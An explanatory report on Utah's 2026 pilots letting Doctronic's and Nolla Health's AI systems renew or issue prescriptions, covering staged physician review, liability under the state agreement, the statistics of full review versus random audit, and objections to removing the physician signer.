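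The first pilot, agreed in January 2026, lets a company called Doctronic use its AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. Patients prove their identity with selfies and a photo ID, and a chatbot asks about their symptoms, other medicines and medical history. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that require regular laboratory tests, and that the AI must refer some cases to a physician. The pilot covers 192 drugs. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

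In October 2026, Utah allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to go further and issue new prescriptions for acne. Its AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The last column of the table is an inference from ordinary negligence law.

| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician stop a bad prescription? | Likely target of a lawsuit |
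|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes, before the patient receives it | The physician and Nolla |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | Only by contacting the patient | Mainly Nolla; the physician if a careless review allowed the harm to continue |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Only if it is in the sample, and then only afterwards | Nolla in nearly every case |

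The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), leaves liability mostly to existing law. It runs for twelve months from the launch and doesn't endorse the technology. Users and third parties who suffer physical harm can still seek any legal remedy against Nolla that the agreement doesn't expressly waive or modify. This clause doesn't distinguish between stages of review. It also doesn't preserve remedies for the Division of Professional Licensing, the state agency that licenses health professionals and is a party to the agreement.

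The middle stage carries the clearest risk of a moral crumple zone. A physician's name will appear in the record beside a prescription that the patient has already started using. If the patient has a severe reaction on the first evening, the physician will have had no chance to prevent it, but a reader of the file might assume the physician could have. Recording the time of the review and calling it an audit rather than an approval would help.

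A right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay. Doctronic has the malpractice coverage for its AI's decisions that its agreement with the state requires, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. This coverage can compensate a patient when no physician was involved, but an insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable. Courts would still have to decide what reasonable care means for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Nolla's patients would also depend on the company having enough insurance or money.

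### Checking every prescription or a sample

The early stages should reveal common errors, but they can easily miss rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that the mistake will occur is less than 10 percent among the first 100 patients and about 39 percent among the first 500.

A clean record after 100 patients is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5 percent. So even a physician who never misses an error can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 3 percent. For a physician who catches only 35 percent of errors, that figure rises to more than 8 percent.

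How well a sample substitutes for full review depends on how the physician uses the time. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and pays for 1,000 minutes of a physician's time. The physician could spend one minute on each prescription and catch 35 percent of the errors. Or the physician could spend 20 minutes on each of 50 randomly chosen prescriptions, forming an independent opinion before looking at the AI's decision, and catch 90 percent of the errors in that sample.

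| | Every prescription, before it goes out | Random sample of 50, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fault: one error a week | Stops one about every 3 weeks | Finds one about every 22 weeks |
| Common fault: 100 errors a week | Stops 35 a week | Finds 4 or 5 a week |
| Apparent error rate with the common fault | 3.5% (the true rate is 10%) | About 9%, with a wide margin of error |

On these assumptions, the quick check is better for patients unless it misses more than 95 percent of errors, at which point reviewing the sample would catch more. A physician who approved prescriptions in 1.2 seconds each, the pace ProPublica reported at Cigna, could easily miss that many, but one who read each prescription for a minute probably wouldn't.

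The sample is better at showing how often the AI is wrong. With the quick check, the company would see 35 corrections among 1,000 prescriptions and might conclude that the AI made about a third as many errors as it really did. The sample's estimate would be about right on average but imprecise. Five errors in 50, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 22 percent. The company could improve both methods by secretly adding some prescriptions with known errors to see how many the physician misses.

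A physician who approves all 1,000 prescriptions has to stay alert through long runs of sound ones and answer for each. Auditing 50 is closer to an ordinary consultation, and the physician can hardly be responsible for the 950 they never saw. Auditing also allows more time for each prescription reviewed. If five minutes each were enough, the 50 would take about four hours a week, compared with nearly 17 for a quick check of all 1,000.

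Companies could have a physician review every patient with an unusual history and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because an AI system that misses a risky patient won't flag that patient for review.

### Objections to removing the signer

Doctors, lawyers and public health experts have raised alarms about the Doctronic pilot, and whether doctors should be able to veto the AI remains an open question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern to the state, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

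Patients lose a physician's individual judgment. A chatbot can ask a fixed set of questions well, but a physician might notice that a patient's "acne" is really another skin disease, or that it appeared after she started a new medicine. Restricting Nolla's AI to skin treatments limits the harm from a wrong prescription, but it doesn't help a patient who needed a different diagnosis. If an auditor later notices a pattern of such errors, future patients benefit, but earlier ones may have spent months on the wrong cream.

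Doctronic's early results suggest that physicians were contributing something. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that, in company data from before the launch, the AI agreed with physicians in more than 99 percent of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations.

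These physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and some of them may have been overcautious, so the figure isn't an error rate for the AI. But if even half of those disagreements were justified, the physicians' sign-off was more than nominal, because removing it at that point would have let through about one unsuitable renewal in every 22. The state has started an independent review.

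Supporters of the pilots reply that many patients have no physician available to sign promptly. Doctronic's example is someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and misses doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. For this patient, an AI system that is right most of the time may be much safer than waiting. The argument is strongest for renewals of a long-standing treatment and weaker for a new acne prescription, where a few weeks' delay is rarely dangerous and nobody has yet confirmed the diagnosis.

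Removing the signer also removes someone a licensing board can question and suspend. Utah can end a pilot or decline to renew it, which affects the company more than disciplining one physician would. But a physician can recognise a repeated mistake from a few patients and has a professional duty to act on it. Once most prescriptions go out without a physician seeing them, the company has to find repeated mistakes in its own data, where a patient affected by a rare error may look like any other patient who never came back.
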